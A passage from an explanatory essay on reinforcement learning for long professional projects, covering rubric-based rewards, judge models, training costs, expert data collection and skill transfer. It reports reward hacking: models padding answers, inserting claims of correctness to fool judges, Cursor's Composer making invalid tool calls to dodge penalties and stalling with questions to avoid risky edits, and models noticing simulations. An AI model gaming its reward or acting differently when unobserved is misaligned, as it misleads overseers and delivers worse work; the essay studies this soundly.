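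ProRubric still leaves more than 60% of the loss. Its reward adds up the groups, so adding material still raises the reward, and ProRubric's answers were over three times as long as the untrained model's. Two judge models that compared the answers without a rubric disagreed about whether ProRubric's were better than the untrained model's. However, the untrained model's cautious answers met few of the detailed criteria, so they aren't an ideal to return to.

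Imitation did better on this measure. A model trained on the sample answers published with the rubrics scored 66.3 for appropriateness, well above the untrained model, and matched ProRubric on HealthBench. For medical advice, at least, the model learned more about what matters from good examples than from a rubric. But imitation lowered its GPQA-Diamond score from 41.1 to 36.0.

The effect also depends on the field. Adding up criteria lowered appropriateness by 29 points in medicine, 11 in science and 7 in dialogue, but raised it by 16 in writing. The researchers don't know why it rose in writing.

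### Changing what the judge scores

In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) try to stop a model from relying on particular criteria. At each training step, they remove a random 30 to 50% of the rubric's criteria and score every attempt at a question on the same remaining criteria. A trick that satisfies one criterion then earns a reward only some of the time.

They trained Qwen3 models with up to 8 billion parameters, using GPT-4o-mini as the judge. As a stronger check, they had Claude Sonnet 4.6 grade the same models on other benchmarks. The results below are for the largest model, with half the criteria removed.

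| | Best score | Average late in training |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine, full rubric | 31.2 | 28.2 |
| Medicine, Rubric Dropout | 31.5 | 30.1 |
| Science, full rubric | 67.5 | 50.4 |
| Science, Rubric Dropout | 69.8 | 57.4 |

Rubric Dropout slows the decline but doesn't prevent it. In science, the score still fell 16 points from its peak, compared with 21 without dropout. Late in training on medical tasks, the weak judge still credited 37% of criteria that the stronger judge rejected. The peak scores in medicine were nearly the same with and without dropout, so stopping the ordinary run at its peak would have worked better than continuing with dropout. But a developer would need a better judge, or a warning sign like the one Mahmoud and colleagues propose, to recognise the peak.

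The method also works less well when a rubric has redundant criteria. If three criteria express the same requirement in different words, removing half the criteria at random eliminates all three only about one time in eight. Yang and colleagues therefore tried removing similar criteria together, which improved the results further.

Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*, grade attempts at questions about images, such as charts and diagrams, using programs wherever they can. For a criterion with a definite answer, a language model finds the relevant value in the attempt and a program compares it with the correct one. The language model can't see the correct value, so it can't copy it. A judge assesses the other criteria. If an attempt fails any essential criterion, its whole reward is zero.

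Researchers started from a Qwen model with 30 billion parameters and used three collections of questions to compare training with rubrics to training on the final answer alone. The average score over 15 benchmarks was 0.8 to 1.7 points higher with rubrics. The best model reached 78.2, up from 73.5 before training.

They also tested the grader on deliberately bad answers. It wrongly gave credit for 11.5% of criteria on answers that never stated a conclusion, and for 18% on answers written to fool it. Without the programs, these figures were 15.1% and 21.2%. Attacks succeeded more often on the criteria that programs checked (21.4%) than on those the judge handled (13.7%), presumably because a language model still has to find the value that the program checks.

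A program could check part of the billing job by comparing the number of invoices before and after the migration, but the judge would still have to decide whether the engineer had divided the system in a sensible place.

A judge can also accept an answer because it contains a claim that it is correct. *OPD Before RL* (2026) found such claims in the answers of trained models. The researchers regraded the answers, telling the judge to give no credit for the claims alone and to quote supporting text for each criterion about content. In one run, after 600 training steps, all eight answers got full marks on 41% of questions, so the rubric provided no training signal there, even if the answers differed in quality.

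### Whether models can write sound rubrics

Training on tens of thousands of questions requires as many rubrics, so developers often have language models write them. Qin and colleagues tested 11 models as rubric writers on questions where the honest answer is that the evidence doesn't support a conclusion. Another model saw each rubric and wrote the answer most likely to score well. The researchers counted a rubric as exploited if that answer scored at least as high as an honest one while making claims the evidence didn't support.

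One question required a single probability that the drug ivermectin prevents COVID-19, but the evidence included no trials of prevention. Claude Sonnet wrote a rubric that gave full credit for "0.0%", reasoning that no trials meant no effect. An answer of 0.0% got 100 points, and an honest answer that said nobody could estimate the probability got 36.

Across 150 such questions, the exploited share ranged from 8% for Claude Opus 5 to 26% for GPT-5.4-mini. On 45 harder questions, the lowest share was 36%. When Qin and colleagues told three of the rubric writers to reward faithful use of the evidence, the shares fell from 36% to 22%, from 42% to 36%, and from 67% to 49%. Rubrics based on a list of claims the evidence did and didn't allow were never exploited. So good rubrics for these questions are possible, but their writers have to know in advance that the questions have no answer.

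The percentages depend heavily on which model judges whether an answer is dishonest. When Qin and colleagues changed only this model for one set of rubrics and answers, the exploited share rose from 33% to 76% with one replacement and to 67% with another. They also didn't train a model on the rubrics. A model in training usually wouldn't have access to the rubric and would have to find its faults by trial and error, so it might miss some that their attacker found.

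Other researchers are trying to repair rubrics automatically. *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs them before training begins, and *MetaRubric* (2026) revises them during training in response to the model's answers. Revising during training can catch tricks that nobody foresaw, but only if the revision process identifies them as tricks.

### What small experiments leave open

The models trained in these studies are small by current standards, and GPT-4o-mini, the judge in several of them, is old and weak. A frontier developer can pay for better judges and have experts read samples of the work. Mahmoud and colleagues' results suggest that better judges would help a lot. Cost remains a constraint because Yang and colleagues' stronger judge cost 20 times as much as GPT-4o-mini, and every training attempt needs a score.

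A more capable model might also find subtler ways to please a judge. In *Checking the Checkers*, models trained with judges that reason before scoring learned to write answers that fooled both those judges and the stronger judge used as a check. Their answers won 89.6% of comparisons on a creative-writing benchmark. In the other studies, researchers could see the problem because the stronger judge's score fell while the training score rose. If both judges had been fooled, the training would have looked successful.

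A developer training its most capable model may have no clearly better model to use as a check. Human experts could check instead, but they are slow and often disagree. Another option is to look at the training run instead of the scores. *Checking the Checkers* reports that an auditing agent without access to the judge identified all six runs in which models had learned to exploit the judge. However, researchers had planted the biases in those judges, and natural biases may be harder to recognise.

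The medical and science experiments also graded single answers. A doctor who read "My baby has a fever" would probably first ask how old the baby is, and an engineer asked to split a billing system would also start with questions. A rubric can give credit for a good question, but the question's value depends on how the model uses the reply, which grading a single answer doesn't measure.

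## How much training signal long projects can supply

Even with a perfect grader, a model would have to attempt the billing job many times to learn much from it. The project's length makes this difficult. Each attempt uses more computing power than a short task would and is less likely to succeed. The score also arrives later, and that one score has to guide thousands of decisions.

### An hour's work and a month's work

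If a working month is 160 hours and one bad hour ruins the project, a model that gets each hour right 95% of the time completes about one month-long project in 3,700. At 97.6% it completes 2% of them, and at 99% it completes 20%. A bad hour doesn't always ruin a real project, because engineers catch many of their own mistakes, but a small weakness in hourly work can still make success on the whole project very rare.

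At a success rate of 2%, 64 attempts have a 73% chance of including at least one success, but each result carries little information. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. If a model succeeds with probability $p$, a pass-or-fail result carries on average at most

$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

bits. At 2%, a failure is what everyone expected, so it conveys only 0.03 bits. A success conveys 5.6 bits but happens once in fifty attempts. The average is 0.14 bits, and all 64 attempts together supply about nine.

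The next table compares two assignments, assuming that the model produces 500,000 tokens for each hour of human work, at $15 per million tokens and 100 tokens per second. Erdil and colleagues used the first two figures for a single attempt. The one-hour assignment has a 50% success rate because developers can choose from many short tasks and pick those of the most useful difficulty.

| | One-hour assignment | One-month assignment |
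|---|---|---|
| Tokens per attempt | 0.5 million | 80 million |
| Computing cost per attempt | $7.50 | $1,200 |
| Time per attempt | 1.4 hours | 9.3 days |
| Success rate | 50% | 2% |
| Information per attempt, at most | 1 bit | 0.14 bits |
| Cost per bit | $7.50 | about $8,500 |
| Cost per success | $15 | $60,000 |

The month-long assignment costs 160 times as much per attempt but over 1,100 times as much per bit. Running 64 attempts at each of 1,000 such projects would cost about $77 million, which a large laboratory could still afford. Anthropic alone spends billions of dollars a quarter on computing power.

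Spending more money is less effective at reducing the time training takes. If all the attempts run at once and each update waits for them to finish, 100 updates take under six days with the one-hour assignment and two and a half years with the one-month assignment. Faster hardware would help, as would having several agents share one project. A developer could also keep training on attempts from older copies of the model while new attempts run, but training language models this way tends to become unstable. Attempts also finish at different times, which leaves machines idle. A write-up of a talk by the coding company Cursor, published by the conference AI Engineer, describes how Cursor spreads work across its machines to reduce this idle time.

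These figures also assume the grader can score a project as soon as it ends. If the score depends on what happens when the tax rules change a year later, the developer will probably have replaced the model by then.

It is also hard to tell from a single score which decisions affected it. Suppose that putting the tax code in the right place raises the chance of a successful migration from 2% to 3%. A researcher would need about 3,800 attempts with each choice to have an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the usual significance threshold, at a total cost of about $9 million. If a good choice in a one-hour assignment raised success by the same proportion, from 50% to 75%, 55 attempts with each choice would be enough and would cost about $800. Training doesn't test decisions one at a time like this, and it reinforces a habit that helps in thousands of different projects in all of them.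 But the effect of a decision that matters in only a few projects could easily be hidden by random variation in the scores.

### Ord's estimate and the replies

In *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025), Toby Ord of the University of Oxford estimated how much information reinforcement learning can supply. A model trained to predict text learns from every token. Early in training, it can learn at most about 16 bits per token, which is roughly the information needed to pick one token out of about 100,000. Later, most tokens are easy to predict, and Ord puts the figure at about 3 bits.

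In reinforcement learning with a pass-or-fail score, the model gets at most one bit of information per attempt. Reasoning models in 2025 often wrote more than 10,000 tokens per attempt. Ord guessed that an attempt at a task that takes a person about an hour and a half would use a million tokens, so on such tasks a given amount of computing power supplies roughly a millionth as much information as text prediction does. The one-month assignment in the table supplies one bit per 570 million tokens. Ord cites the writer Steve Newman's remark that a model training on projects this long would progress slowly, since it would learn only one bit a month.

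Ord lists several caveats. His figures are upper limits on what a model could learn, and it may learn much less in either kind of training. Information also varies in usefulness. It is nearly always useful to know whether an attempt succeeded, but rarely useful to know the exact wording of a hasty internet comment.

*How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency*, a blog post from July 2026, develops this last point into a reply. It starts from the observation that reinforcement learning often takes a model from barely managing a task to doing it almost perfectly within hundreds or a few thousand updates. Ten updates can already produce a strong gain. Training the model to imitate its own successful attempts supplies a signal at every token, so it would work better than reinforcement learning if only the number of bits mattered, but in practice it works less well.

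The suggested explanation is that most of the information in imitation concerns incidental wording, which obscures the part that bears on success. A reward supplies far fewer bits, but they all concern success. *Scaling Reinforcement Learning* (Dylan Patel and AJ, 2025) gives an example consistent with this, in which one stage of training for Alibaba's Qwen model produced noticeable gains from fewer than 4,000 questions with answers. However, finding these questions took a lot of computing power, because they had to be as hard as possible while still within the model's reach.

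The post is explicitly speculative, and its explanation has two limits that matter for the billing job. Reinforcement learning can make only a fairly small change to the model, so the model must already succeed sometimes. The explanation also assumes that the reward measures exactly what people want. If the grader ignores where the tax code goes, not all of the few bits it supplies are about success.

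Ord accepts that reinforcement learning has worked, but he guesses that its low information content makes the gains narrow, so that models improve greatly on the tasks developers choose and much less on others. The July post starts from the fast gains and reaches a similar conclusion, attributing them to training on a narrow objective.

In a second paper, *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, Ord used benchmark results from OpenAI's reasoning models to compare the gains from using more computing power for reinforcement learning with the gains from letting the finished model use more when it answers. Ord found that it typically took 10,000 times as much computing power in training to match the gain from 100 times as much when answering. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) replies that there is little data on how reinforcement learning scales, and that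 the cost of reaching a given level of ability falls quickly.

Models' success at very large programming tasks is good evidence against the most pessimistic reading of Ord's numbers. But those tasks are easy to check, so a model can test its own work every few minutes instead of waiting for a final score. It has much less to test when it is deciding where to divide a billing system.

### Scoring steps along the way

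The most obvious remedy is to give scores before the end. Suppose a grader checks the migration after each of its 20 working days, and the model passes each check 82% of the time. Its chance of passing all 20 is still about 2%. But if the checks are independent and the work continues after a failed one, each check supplies up to 0.68 bits, and an attempt supplies nearly 14 bits, almost 100 times as much as a single final score. Each check also applies to only one day's decisions, so it is easier to tell which decisions helped.

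Final scores also reward right answers reached by wrong reasoning, and intermediate scores can correct this. Patel and AJ think rewarding such answers is why OpenAI's o3 model invented facts so often, and they suggest scoring parts of the reasoning separately. Their explanation is a conjecture about one model, but the mechanism is plausible.

Somebody has to recognise progress before the outcome is known, which is difficult. On the second day, the engineer might list every place in the code that deals with tax, and a program could check that list. On the fourth day, she might propose a boundary between the two halves, but nobody can be sure yet that it is a good one. If the best attempt starts with a week of talking to the finance team and writing no code, a grader that expects some code each day would score it lowest.

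A developer could also replace a pass-or-fail grade with a finer score. A 32-bit score could in theory carry up to 32 bits of information, but Ord doubts that a model could extract more than a few useful bits.

### Splitting the project into parts

A developer could instead train the model on 160 separate one-hour tasks, which are quick to attempt and score. But someone has to divide the project first, and much of the skill in the billing job is in choosing the parts and noticing when they no longer fit together.

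Separate tasks also start from work somebody else has prepared, whereas in a real project the model starts its second week from whatever it produced in the first. Pan and colleagues found that agents did worse on later changes when they built on their own code, mostly because that code already had faults. A model trained only on clean starting points gets little practice at finding its own earlier mistakes.

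One-hour tasks also provide little signal for training a model to be highly reliable. To complete 85% of month-long projects under the earlier assumptions, a model must complete each hour of work correctly 99.9% of the time. At 99%, each one-hour result carries only 0.08 bits, and all eight attempts in a group succeed 92% of the time, in which case GRPO makes no update. Ord raises the same concern about training for success rates above 99%. Developers can make the one-hour tasks harder, but harder tasks may not produce the mistakes that ruin ordinary work.

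A gentler version is to lengthen the tasks gradually. One of Barber and Denain's interviewees recommended a mix of tasks with success rates of about 0%, 5% and 30%, because training on the easier ones makes some of the impossible ones learnable. Another wanted tasks that draw on shared skills. A developer could start with one-day migrations, then move to one-week and one-month ones. This keeps more of the real project, but it requires good tasks of every length, and each attempt at the longest ones still takes as many resources as before.

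### Simulating colleagues and customers

Simulated people can shorten the wait. A simulated finance director answers a question in seconds instead of after a weekend, and a simulated company can go through a year of tax changes in an afternoon.

Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, who build Cursor's coding model, Composer, consider the user the hardest part of the workplace to simulate. They write in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that a computer is much easier to reproduce than the person using it, and that any model of a user introduces errors of its own. For example, if a simulated director always replied politely and consistently, the AI being trained would get little practice with a real director who contradicts herself.

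In Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Cursor's Federico Cassano says that models sometimes notice they are in a simulation, so training environments have to resemble a user's computer as closely as possible. A model that can tell the difference could learn to work differently in simulated companies than in real ones.

Simulation saves time only when the simulated consequences resemble the real ones. Patel and AJ point out that experiments in biology and chip manufacturing can only run so fast, which is why developers in these fields want accurate digital copies of the equipment. They can build such copies using the laws of physics, but nobody has equally good laws for predicting what a company's customers will ask for next year.

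### Imitating records of experts' work

Imitation gets more training signal from a long project than reinforcement learning does, because a record of good work supplies a signal at every token. It also needs no grader to score the work. Barber and Denain heard that developers choose imitation when good attempts are fairly easy to produce and a reliable grader is hard to build. One founder said that laboratories behind the leaders prefer imitation because large-scale reinforcement learning is difficult to run.

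Imitation can also prepare a model for reinforcement learning. The July 2026 post describes this preparation as one purpose of "mid-training", a stage between general text prediction and reinforcement learning. Under the assumptions in the table, a model that completes one in 1,000 month-long projects costs $1.2 million per success. If imitation raises its success rate to 2%, the cost falls to $60,000.

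However, records of professional work mostly contain results. People write documents for their readers, and a client who asks whether to sign a contract wants a recommendation, not the three arguments the lawyer tried and dropped. A code history stores the versions an engineer chose to save, often after she has tidied them up, but not the conversation in a meeting or on the phone that changed her mind. Since the company built only one of the possible designs, no record shows how the others would have worked out.

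Suppose an engineer made tax a separate service because the finance director told her about Germany. The code history contains the service but not the director's remark. For a model trained to imitate that history, it is an example of an expert choosing a design for no visible reason, and the model may learn to choose confidently without asking anyone.

### Paying for professionals' work and recording it

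AI labs are trying several ways to get more of this material. According to Outlook Business' *OpenAI Asks Contractors to Upload Real-World Work to Train Next-Gen AI Agents*, which is based on reporting by *Wired*, OpenAI and the data company Handshake AI asked contractors to submit files from their past and current jobs. The contractors were to include the original request with each piece of work, but this still leaves out the steps between the request and the finished work.

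Much of this work belongs to employers and clients. OpenAI gave contractors a tool called "Superstar Scrubbing" to help remove private and proprietary details. A contractor can replace a customer's name without making a file much less useful for training. But the confidential part is often the reason for the decision, such as an unannounced plan to enter the German market, and removing it makes the file less useful for teaching judgement.

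Other professionals produce new material instead of handing over old work. Dagens PS's *Så mycket tjänar läkare och jurister på att träna AI*, a Swedish report, describes the company Mercor, which has more than 100,000 doctors, lawyers, engineers and researchers in its network and says it pays them over $4 million a day. Its average rate is $111 an hour, and it advertises $110 to $250 for doctors, $60 to $180 for finance experts and $60 to $150 for lawyers. Its chief executive, Brendan Foody, says laboratories want three to four times as many experts as it can supply. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) reports that recruiters now offer attorneys $400 an hour.

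At these prices, experts could grade a fairly large number of long projects. If a reviewer needed four hours for each of the 64,000 attempts in the earlier example, the reviews would take 256,000 hours and cost about $28 million at Mercor's average rate, roughly what Mercor pays out in a week. It would be harder to find reviewers who understood each company well enough to judge the work.

The professionals mostly do tasks much shorter than a long project. They write a case hard enough to make the model fail, then correct its answer. *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), published by the Chinese news site 凤凰网, describes the job through a writer it calls Katya. She joined several hundred people who wrote sample questions for a chatbot, an ideal answer to each, and a detailed list of what made that answer ideal. Each task took several hours, and nobody told her whose model she was training or for what purpose.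 The project stopped after two days, and a supervisor later said it was cancelled. A worker in that position can write general standards for good copy, but she can't say what a particular client needs.

Recording people while they work captures more of the process. In April 2026 Meta began installing software on its US employees' computers that logs mouse movements, clicks and keystrokes in selected applications and takes occasional screenshots. International Business Times' *Meta Installs Software to Track US Employees' Mouse Movements and Keystrokes* cites memos obtained by Reuters that describe the aim as building agents that do everyday computer work. Mint's *‘Eye of Sauron’, ‘super uncomfortable’* reports that tens of thousands of employees are involved.

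Employees could not opt out at first, and more than 1,800 signed a petition against the programme. They worried that it would record passwords, immigration documents and card details. In June Meta allowed them to pause the recording for up to 30 minutes. Later that month an engineer found that people across the company could access the data, which reportedly included private conversations. Meta switched the programme off within hours. It was still suspended in mid-September, according to Business Standard's *Meta tried to turn employee activity into AI data. The plan backfired* (2026).

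Accounts of whether the recordings helped are contradictory. In July, a manager said Meta had not used them to train its latest models, according to NDTV's *Meta Was Collecting Employee Data To Train Its AI*. The same month, chief technology officer Andrew Bosworth said they had been more useful than the company expected. Meta has not explained how it used them.

Even a complete recording of this kind would mainly have taught how to use menus and keyboard shortcuts, as Meta intended. It could show that an engineer deleted a paragraph or opened a file twice, but it would include her reasons only if she typed them.

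### Learning from users after release

Developers can also release a model and treat its users as the graders, which avoids the errors that simulated users introduce. Cursor collects billions of tokens from people's sessions with Composer, converts their reactions into rewards, updates the model, tests it for new faults and releases it again. Jackson and colleagues say the cycle takes about five hours.

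In a comparison between versions of Composer 1.5, the share of the agent's edits that stayed in the code rose by 2.28%, the share of users who sent a dissatisfied follow-up fell by 3.13%, and responses came 10.3% faster. These are Cursor's own figures, and the gains are modest, but Cursor can repeat the cycle several times a day, so each gain doesn't need to be large. Cursor also still relies on simulated work, and it credits more complex training environments, among other changes, for the improvement in its later model, Composer 2.5.

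Composer also found ways to exploit the rewards. Cursor originally discarded attempts in which the model made an invalid request to a tool, so Composer learned to make invalid requests on tasks it was likely to fail, to avoid a penalty. Later it learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, because it couldn't lose points for code it hadn't written. Cursor noticed that the model was editing less and changed the reward. On the billing job, a good engineer asks many questions before she edits anything, so either rewarding or penalising questions can produce the wrong behaviour.

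Users' reactions are noisy, and Cursor needs large batches to see any progress. One likely reason is that each user's request is different. GRPO compares several attempts at the same task, but a company will let a model migrate its billing system only once. A bad score may mean that the model did poor work or that the old system was badly built, and it takes data from many customers to tell the two apart.

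Composer usually gets feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit. Jackson and colleagues expect agents on longer tasks to get less frequent but clearer feedback, because users will judge a finished result. A finance director who receives the new billing system after a month can say whether the invoices were right. But she may keep every line of the copied tax code because she has no reason yet to look at it.

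## Whether trained skills carry over to untrained work

A company migrates its billing system once, so nobody can train a model on that exact migration in advance. The training has to use other work, and its value depends on transfer, meaning improvement on work the model didn't train on. Unless skills transfer widely, each part of a senior engineer's job has to be specified with its own tasks and grader.

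The four positions lead to different predictions. If Erdil and colleagues are right about building environments, a model trained in enough varied environments should also improve in ones it has never seen. If high-level work can't be fully specified, training should help with whatever resembles the graded work but do little for qualities that no grader measured. If the right training task doesn't ensure reliable work, bad habits should transfer along with skills. And if high-level work is close to general intelligence, practice at narrow tasks should bring narrow gains unless it strengthens an ability that many jobs use, such as finding out what other people need.

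### Software fixes and other subjects

*SWE-RL* (Wei, Duchenne and colleagues, 2025), an early test of this, used reinforcement learning to train Meta's Llama 3.3 70B on one kind of task, repairing code from a description of the fault. The grader compared the text of the model's edit with the human fix, without running any tests, and gave a score between 0 and 1, or −1 if the answer had the wrong format.

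They then tested the model on five other kinds of task. For comparison, they trained a second copy to imitate worked solutions based on the same fixes, along with general coding and conversation examples.

| Kind of task | Before training | After imitation | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing short functions | 76.2 | 73.2 | 79.9 |
| Using software libraries | 28.8 | 25.0 | 28.8 |
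| Reasoning about what code does | 61.2 | 71.8 | 73.6 |
| Mathematics, strict marking | 63.2 | 54.0 | 73.7 |
| Mathematics, lenient marking | 70.9 | 71.7 | 73.7 |
| General knowledge | 86.5 | 85.3 | 86.8 |

The paper reports better results on all five, but the scores for using libraries didn't change, and general knowledge rose by only 0.3 points. Mathematics rose by 10.5 points under strict marking, which accepts an answer only in the requested format. It rose by 2.8 points under lenient marking, so most of the gain under strict marking came from following the format.

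The paper also reports that imitation lowered average performance, but this too depends on how strictly the mathematics was marked. The imitation model's average score across the five kinds of task fell by 1.3 points with strict marking and rose by 0.7 with lenient marking. The clearest transfer was in reasoning about code, where imitation did nearly as well as reinforcement learning.

Wei and colleagues found another kind of transfer, between tasks that are more like the parts of a job. They trained a model only to repair faults, but it could also do the other steps in their full repair system: finding the right file, writing tests that reproduced the fault, and choosing which existing tests to run. However, people had laid out these steps in advance, so the model didn't have to work out what the job required.

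### Training in one environment and testing in others

Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, measured transfer between environments that differ much more. They used two small Qwen2.5 models and five text environments: a web shop, a search engine for answering questions, a household, a crafting game and a simple grid world. They trained each model in one environment, then tested it in all five.

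In the environment used for training, scores rose by 50.7 points on average for the 3-billion-parameter model and 41.5 for the 7-billion one. In the other four environments, they rose by 3.3 and 3.4 points.

Individual results vary widely around the averages. Training on the search engine raised the larger model's score in the web shop from 28.6 to 47.1. Before training, the model tended to paste the whole instruction into the shop's search box. Afterwards it searched for the important details and picked them out of the results, which is useful with both the search engine and the shop.

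Training in the grid world lowered the same model's score in the web shop from 28.6 to 10.3. The grid world lists the available actions at every step, and Xi and colleagues think the model came to depend on the list. If so, the model resembles the CoinRun agent that learned to run right, because its habit worked only while the list was there. But this explanation may be incomplete, because the same training raised the smaller model's score in the web shop from 15.3 to 28.4.

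Similar subject matter is less important for carrying skills over than it might seem. *Verifiable Hidden Dynamics Play* (2026) trained a model in generated environments whose rules it had to discover. The model's average score rose by 0.56 on new examples of the trained problems and by 0.63 on unfamiliar optimisation problems. The gains were smaller, between 0.16 and 0.24, when the problems required decisions with a different structure or limited how much the model could probe. *Paying Less Generalization Tax* (2026), an exploratory comparison of four training environments, found that properties related to planning helped explain which environments best preserved ability on other tasks.

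A model could benefit from practising on other companies' billing systems and still do badly on a new one if the job requires different decisions. For example, a migration that should go ahead may involve nearly the same code as one that should be called off.

### Simulated companies and connected services

The five environments above are mostly games and simple simulations. In *EnterpriseBench Corecraft*, Mehta, Ritchie and colleagues (2026) used an environment closer to office work, a simulated computer-parts retailer with 23 tools and more than 2,500 linked records, including customers, orders and warranties. They trained GLM 4.6, an open model with 357 billion parameters, on 1,000 customer-support tasks. A judge model scored GLM's final responses against rubrics written by experts.

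In *CrossEnv*, Yu, Lan and colleagues (2026) generated tasks that span several services. An agent might have to book a restaurant using the arrival time from a flight service and the address from a hotel service. They first trained Qwen3 models to imitate solutions to single-service tasks, then used reinforcement learning on tasks with more services.

*Beyond Simply Environment Scaling* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) trained models on environments with images and tested whether it is better to use all the available environments or a selected few. The table gives the result for a selection of 30, with all gains in percentage points.

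| | Model | Training environments | Gain on the trained kind of work | Gain on untrained work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xi and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B | 1 of 5 | 41.5 | 3.4 |
| Mehta and colleagues | GLM 4.6 | 1 company | 11.4 | 2.0 to 7.4 |
| Yu and colleagues | Qwen3-8B | Drawn from 1,483 service descriptions | 28.0 | 0.8 to 9.2 |
| Zhu and colleagues | Qwen3-VL-4B | 30 of 200 | 24.6 | 7.2 |

The tests differ in difficulty, so the rows aren't strictly comparable. Still, training on the simulated retailer raised scores on outside tests by a large amount relative to the gain on its own tasks. One likely reason is that the outside tests also involved calling software tools, and one was about retail customer service. By contrast, each of Xi and colleagues' environments had its own commands.

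Toolathlon was the test furthest from the retailer model's training. This benchmark has 108 long tasks in 32 applications, such as grading coursework and managing servers. The model's success rate rose from 18.8% to 25.6%. It also became more consistent, completing 19 tasks in all three runs, up from 10.

Mehta and colleagues attribute the transfer to the quality, variety and realism of their environment. They work for Surge AI, which sells such environments. Their results show that a detailed simulated company can teach skills that work elsewhere, but the team didn't train a model on a simpler version for comparison, so it's unclear whether the detail was necessary.

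Yu and colleagues ran a comparison of this kind. They started from the same imitation-trained model and applied reinforcement learning on either single-service or multi-service tasks. On a benchmark of general assistant work, the multi-service model scored 20.0% and the single-service model 15.4%. The multi-service model was also better at using one tool's output correctly in a later step (11.7% against 1.7%).

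They also tested pairs of services that the model had used separately in training but never together. Success rose by 16 points on these new pairs, compared with 28 points on familiar ones. This is encouraging for the billing job, where much of the new work combines familiar things. But Yu and colleagues caution that their results don't show that the model can work reliably in entirely new services.

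### Variety and number of environments

Training a model on more environments doesn't necessarily help its skills carry over to new ones. Zhu and colleagues kept total computing power fixed and tested each trained model on environments it hadn't seen.

| Training of the 4-billion-parameter model | Single-step tasks | Tasks with several steps |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13.8 | 9.5 |
| All 200 environments | 17.6 | 8.3 |
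| 30 chosen at random from the usual categories | 17.9 | 7.1 |
| 30 chosen for complementary abilities | 21.0 | 12.2 |

To choose the last 30 environments, they had a language model break down attempts in each environment into abilities, such as locating a target, and ended up with 72 core abilities. They then added one environment at a time, preferring those that covered new abilities, weren't redundant, and didn't push the model's weights in a direction that conflicted with the others. When they ignored such conflicts, most of the advantage disappeared.

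With a fixed training budget, each environment gets less practice when there are 200 than when there are 30, and Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that some may have had too little. Mixing environments lowered performance by 10.7% in the visual versions, but by only 1.3% when they replaced the images with text. Most coding and office environments are closer to the text versions, so a laboratory that trains on them and increases its computing budget may have less reason to be selective about which ones it includes.

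Other evidence also favours variety, though much of it has gaps. *EnvFactory* (2026) found that increasing the number of environments from 50 to 75 helped more than increasing it from 75 to 85, and suggests that the later ones overlapped. But the first increase added 25 environments and the second only ten, so the second gain could be smaller without any overlap. In *A Deep Dive into Scaling RL for Code Generation with Synthetic Data* (2026), a model trained on 20,000 artificial problems of four kinds did better on mathematics, which it hadn't trained on, than one trained on 25,000 real programming-contest problems. The two sets differed in origin as well as variety.

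*Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), a survey of this research, concludes that agents improve steadily each time the number of training environments is multiplied, but that the gains soon level off without diversity. The survey treats number and diversity as complements. *Scalable Environments Drive Generalizable Agents* (2026) distinguishes adding tasks under the same rules from adding environments with different rules. It argues that agents trained in a narrow set of fixed environments often fail when the rules change. A thousand billing migrations at companies with the same software and the same cooperative finance director would count as more tasks under the same rules.

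Skills trained on a varied collection of tasks do not always transfer reliably. *Agent World Model* (2026) describes 1,000 artificial environments for everyday tasks and reports strong generalisation on three benchmarks. Yu and colleagues, who were testing it as a competitor's method, ran its 8-billion-parameter model on four benchmarks. It scored the same as the model without this training on three and lower on the fourth. However, *Rufus-Air* (2026) trained a different model on environments from the same project and found gains of 7.8 and 9.8 points on two outside benchmarks.

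The way a model calls its tools might explain some of this disagreement. The original training rewarded a two-step procedure of finding a tool and then using it, while *Rufus-Air* listed all the tools at the start. A model could have learned the procedure along with more general skills, and then done worse where it didn't apply. Nobody has tested this explanation directly.

How well skills carry over may also depend on the subject of the tasks. A founder whom Barber and Denain interviewed said that mathematics tasks are easy to create but transfer less well to other abilities. The tasks that are easiest to grade may therefore be among the less useful for teaching professional work.

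### From easy tasks to hard ones

When people can grade only the easier examples of a job, it would help if training on them also taught the model to do the harder ones. Researchers call this easy-to-hard generalisation. Xi and colleagues tested it by grouping each environment's tasks by how often the untrained 7-billion-parameter model succeeded. They trained one copy on the easy tasks and another on the hard ones, then tested both on new hard tasks.

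| Environment | Untrained | Trained on easy tasks | Trained on hard tasks | Share of the gain that easy tasks provided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web shop | 17.4 | 77.5 | 81.4 | 94% |
| Search engine | 10.4 | 21.1 | 27.0 | 64% |
| Crafting game | 16.0 | 47.4 | 57.3 | 76% |
| Household | 21.4 | 89.7 | 94.6 | 93% |
| Grid world | 47.9 | 76.1 | 77.9 | 94% |

Training on easy tasks produced most of the gain in every case. It helped least with the search engine, where a model also needs knowledge of the world and gets little feedback on a bad query. Training on easy tasks and then hard ones often worked better than mixing them.

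Skills can also carry over to longer tasks. Yu and colleagues trained on tasks that required at most 14 tool calls and tested on ones that required up to 28. Their two larger models passed a larger share of the checks as training progressed, although a model can pass more checks without finishing the task. The model in *Verifiable Hidden Dynamics Play* completed five runs of a simulation without going bankrupt. Each run took between 1,147 and 1,825 turns, compared with an average of about 60 in the generated environments.

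These results weaken the objection that a developer must train a model on month-long projects to get one that can do them. But the hard tasks in Xi and colleagues' experiment had the same rules, tools and definition of success as the easy ones. A small billing migration may be easy because the right boundary is obvious, so a model could learn to do such migrations very well without learning how to choose a boundary when several look reasonable.

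### From work that can be graded to work that cannot

Researchers need a score to measure a gain, so all these experiments tested transfer to work that a person or program could grade. They can't directly show whether skills carry over to work that nobody can grade.

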